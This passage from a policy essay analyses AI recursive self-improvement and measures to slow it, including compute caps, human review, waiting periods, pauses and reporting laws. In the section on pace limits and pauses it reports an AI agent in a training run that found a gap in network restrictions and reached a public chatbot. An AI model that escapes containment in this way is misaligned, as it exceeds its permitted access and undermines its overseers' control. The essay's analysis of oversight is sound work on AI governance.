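The rule also has to account for how long a response takes and how much time remains. An 18-month measure that begins when only six months remain will avoid almost none of the loss, so L is too small to justify the measure even if the danger is certain. The opposite mistake is to respond too early, which the rule can encourage because it compares responding now with never responding. If better evidence will arrive while there is still time for the response to work, waiting may be better.

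One objection is that this rule permits drastic action on thin evidence. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability will exceed C/L. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake could call for a halt to AI research based on a one-in-a-million guess, and no number of quiet years would show that the guess was wrong.

But insisting on strong evidence also implies a judgement about costs. Waiting for 90% confidence makes sense only if the response would cost 90% as much as the loss it would prevent. A huge possible loss doesn't automatically justify a response, because L includes only the loss that the response would prevent. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. If so, a pause by one company could prevent very little, or even make matters worse, however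 great the danger. The response can also be very costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development partly because it could benefit medicine and science, though he supports slowing it down.

This reply addresses the arithmetic but not the problem of invented probabilities. A policy can limit that problem by naming in advance the measurements that may raise p, and by letting a burdensome response lapse unless new measurements support it. A one-in-a-million guess would then not justify any response. An outside team's finding that a company has probably doubled its pace would justify at least the first two responses in the table, even if other explanations for the doubling remain possible.

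The evidence for the third response is harder to judge. Anthropic based its November announcement on expectations, which is the right approach if waiting for results would take too long. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also didn't say in the announcement which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the probability of danger is closer to 2% or 20%, and the choice in the table between improving security and halting the largest training runs depends on that probability.

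## Safeguards that do not wait for a warning

Some measures apply from the day they are adopted, so nobody has to decide first whether the danger is closer to 2% or 20%. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several restrictions on recursive self-improvement without arguing for any of them: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on the rise in capability, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. They act on different parts of the feedback loop, which largely determines what each can achieve and what its drawbacks are if no explosion is coming.

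### Computing power changes the speed

If λ is 0.6, halving the computing power that AI researchers run on cuts the pace of progress by about a third. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.2, efficiency would then become infinite after almost 23 years instead of 15. But the gain is still 1.2, so progress accelerates along the same curve, stretched out in time.

A freeze on staff and chips would do more below the threshold than above it. Under a freeze, growth would eventually fade at a gain of 0.9 but keep accelerating at 1.1. Anyone who plans to rely on a freeze therefore has a reason to start it before the threshold, when there may be no visible need for it.

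Speed and gain separate this cleanly only in the simplest models. In the earlier example where AI's earnings help pay for chips, the economic loops contributed 0.4 of the total gain of 1.1, so a cap that removed most of that 0.4 would bring the total below one.

A cap would also leave less spare hardware for an explosion to use. In the scenario with a starting gain of 0.75, Burtsev varies how much computing capacity exists when software reaches the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI). With eight times the capacity that AGI requires, hardware never limits progress. With twice the required capacity, the hardware limit lengthens the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and with three quarters of the required capacity, it delays AGI.

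### Human review lowers the gain

Human review lowers the share of AI's contributions that reach the next system, which is χ in Burtsev's model, and so lowers the gain. Suppose a company's staff can properly check 1,000 AI-proposed changes a month. If AI proposes 800, all the good ones can go through. If a better model proposes 1,600, 600 have to wait, and proposing even more adds nothing. Better AI can then help only by making better proposals. Beyond the staff's capacity, review holds back a larger share of proposals as AI output grows, even if nobody has measured the gain.

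This safeguard lasts only as long as people do the checking. A company under pressure could hire more reviewers, approve changes after a glance, or hand the reviewing to AI.

Staying below the threshold does not guarantee a manageable pace either. In the earlier example of AI that works 100 times as fast as people, leaving the last 1% of the work to people keeps the gain at 0.6 instead of 1.2, but research is still 50 times as fast as it would be without AI.

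Ending a strict limit on AI-run research all at once could cause the abrupt takeoff that Christiano expected if people suddenly became willing to use AI for such research. It seems safer to remove such limits one task at a time and measure the effect after each step.

### Waiting periods lengthen the loop

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the industry (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026), so that work gets a short head start.

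In the comparison with Fermi's pile, such a wait is closer to a delayed neutron than to a "control rod", as Amodei calls it. The pile's cadmium control rods lowered its gain, whereas a longer delay in Burtsev's model slows growth above the threshold but does not move the threshold.

Below the threshold, a wait costs little unless feedback is strong. Some progress has been through no rounds of AI feedback, some through one round, some through two, and so on. On the steady growth path the average is k/(1−k) rounds, so an extra wait of w in each round eventually sets progress back by:

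w · k/(1−k)

A 60-day wait causes a setback of about a week at a gain of 0.1, 76 days at 0.56 and 18 months at 0.9. The setback happens once, and the growth rate afterwards is the same as before.

Above the threshold, a wait matters most when the loop is otherwise short. The table shows how many days the effect of an improvement takes to double at a gain of 1.5. It uses Burtsev's limit for very fast research, in which that effect grows by a factor of k during each delay.

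| Delay without the rule | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 308 | 332 | 410 | 462 |
| 30 days | 51 | 75 | 154 | 205 |
| 7 days | 12 | 36 | 115 | 166 |

A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by a third in the top row and more than ninefold in the bottom row. A company could therefore adopt the rule while each generation still takes months, with little slowdown. The rule would start to slow development significantly if the generations became dangerously short.

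These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that every improvement has to wait. A company could keep improving the software around its existing model, and if those improvements alone had a gain above one, the wait would not restrain them. Amodei's proposed law would cover models that are "significantly more capable", so a company might also train a series of models that each fall just short of that definition.

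*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. That seems right, though four months could still matter a great deal if they came after the first clear signal of acceleration, since outsiders in the earlier example had only six months to respond.

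### Pace limits and pauses

A rule can also limit the pace directly, for example by requiring a two-month pause each time efficiency doubles. At a gain of 1.2, the first doubling in the earlier example would then take 14 months instead of 12, and the twentieth would take 5.2 months instead of 3.2. However strong the feedback, each doubling would take at least two months, so efficiency could rise at most 64-fold in a year.

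Ord's monthly limit would work in a similar way. A cap of 10% a month allows efficiency to triple in a year, which is about the rate in older estimates of ordinary progress. The highest recent estimate is tenfold a year. If it is correct, the cap would already slow companies down, so whoever sets the cap needs to know the current rate.

They also need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before developers train it to do particular tasks. Under his proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan, the company's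 chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still build a model that is much better at AI research.

Amodei's proposed legislation has a similar condition. It would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Neither version requires anyone to know where the threshold is, but both require a way to tell whether safety has improved enough, which may be just as hard to measure.

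OpenAI has shown that a laboratory can stop at short notice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, but kept ChatGPT running. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would resume only after proving that it had closed the gap and doing further adversarial testing.

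The pause ended on 1 October. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This improvement may have been overdue, since TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that a kill switch had failed.

The September pause is good evidence that stopping is technically possible and need not interrupt a company's products. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop because its research was approaching a threshold, since a rise in the gain from 0.9 to 1.1 does not set off an alarm the way an agent escaping onto the internet does. A single 11-day pause also delays progress by at most 11 days and leaves the gain unchanged. To limit an explosion, pauses would have to recur as capability rises.

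### Sharing between laboratories

In the earlier example of North and South, halving the transfer between the two laboratories would lower their joint gain from 1.1 to 0.9, which is below the threshold.

Burtsev's scenarios illustrate how sharing research could affect how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. With free sharing, superintelligence comes 2.8 years after AGI. In another scenario, three laboratories that share little reach AGI after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later, even though Burtsev gives them more research effort and a shorter delay. The numbers are invented, and the scenarios leave out that secrecy would stop outside researchers from checking the laboratories' methods or learning from their safety work. When the laboratories share little, the leading one also gradually pulls away from the others, which might worry people as much as a faster transition would.

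Protecting models from theft avoids most of this drawback. It reduces the transfer to rivals and makes misuse harder, without stopping anyone from publishing safety research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January partly to protect the model's weights better.

### Reports that come on a schedule

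California and New York have reporting laws that do not depend on anyone noticing an acceleration. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, describes both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report an incident within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

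These laws should bring events like OpenAI's September escape to light faster. They will probably do less to reveal a rising gain, because faster research doesn't count as an incident. SB 53 comes closer by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. But a company could fully comply without disclosing how much AI contributes to its research.

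Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that would fill part of the gap: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The third could help most if the computing power used to run AI for research were reported separately, because that share gives a rough estimate of the gain. If every large developer had to publish these figures monthly, outsiders could examine the trend before anyone declared an emergency.

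### Preparing before an explosion

Some preparation has to happen early because there will be no time for it later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. More capable AI could help with some of these decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot defer them all because some will come before that help is available.

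If a legislature now creates the power to order a pause, and evaluators already work inside the companies, a response that would otherwise take 18 months could begin within days. Nobody has to use the power in the meantime. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* recommends "low-regret" steps like these, which have little downside if the risks prove overblown. The essay adds that good preparation might let AI progress faster than it does today, since people could then manage the risks of automated research.

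### Objections to acting early

Rules written early may fit the wrong technology. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then a year after one model barely meets this definition, a developer could match it with about a third as many operations, and the new model would fall outside the definition. Rules about the self-improvement loop itself, such as a required wait before a model is used for internal research, should stay useful longer, but they still need to define which models they cover.

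Restraint may also shift work to rivals. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* reports that about 1,400 employees of such companies have signed an open letter saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that covers all US companies would remove the pressure between them but leave competition with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that US limits would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. That would reduce China's gain but probably not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part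 2”*, thinks that very low risk requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead, and so probably requires an international agreement.

Others distrust the people who propose the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says the proposals may be sincere but that a slower pace would help the leading laboratories strategically. These concerns are good reasons to have governments set the rules and outsiders check compliance, but they are not evidence that the limits would fail.

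The limits may also prove unnecessary. If the gain never reaches one, a cap on computing power would slow medical and scientific research for years to prevent something that would never have happened. This objection is stronger against some measures than others.

| Measure | What it changes | If acceleration is gradual | If the gain stays well below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Speed, and the gain from reinvested revenue | Buys time, at a high price | Slows useful research for little benefit |
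| Human review of AI research | Share of gains passed on | Useful, if people loosen it in steps | Still catches faulty work |
| Wait before research use | Length of the loop | Matters more as generations shorten | Costs days or weeks, once |
| Cap on the pace of progress | Growth rate | Binds only late, if set above the ordinary rate | Never binds, if set above the ordinary rate |
| Secrecy about methods | Joint gain | Slows the industry but weakens outside scrutiny | Mostly a loss |
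| Protection against theft | Joint gain | Useful | Useful against misuse |
| Scheduled reports | Nothing directly | Give early notice | Show that stricter rules are unnecessary |
| Legal powers and evaluators in place | Time needed to respond | Useful | A modest cost, like insurance |

Waiting periods, protection against theft, scheduled reports and legal preparation are therefore worth having whichever of the three views is correct. If Naam is right that the current gain is only 0.1 to 0.2, a 60-day wait would delay AI progress by one to two weeks in total. A cap that halved computing power would slow research by about a third while it lasted.
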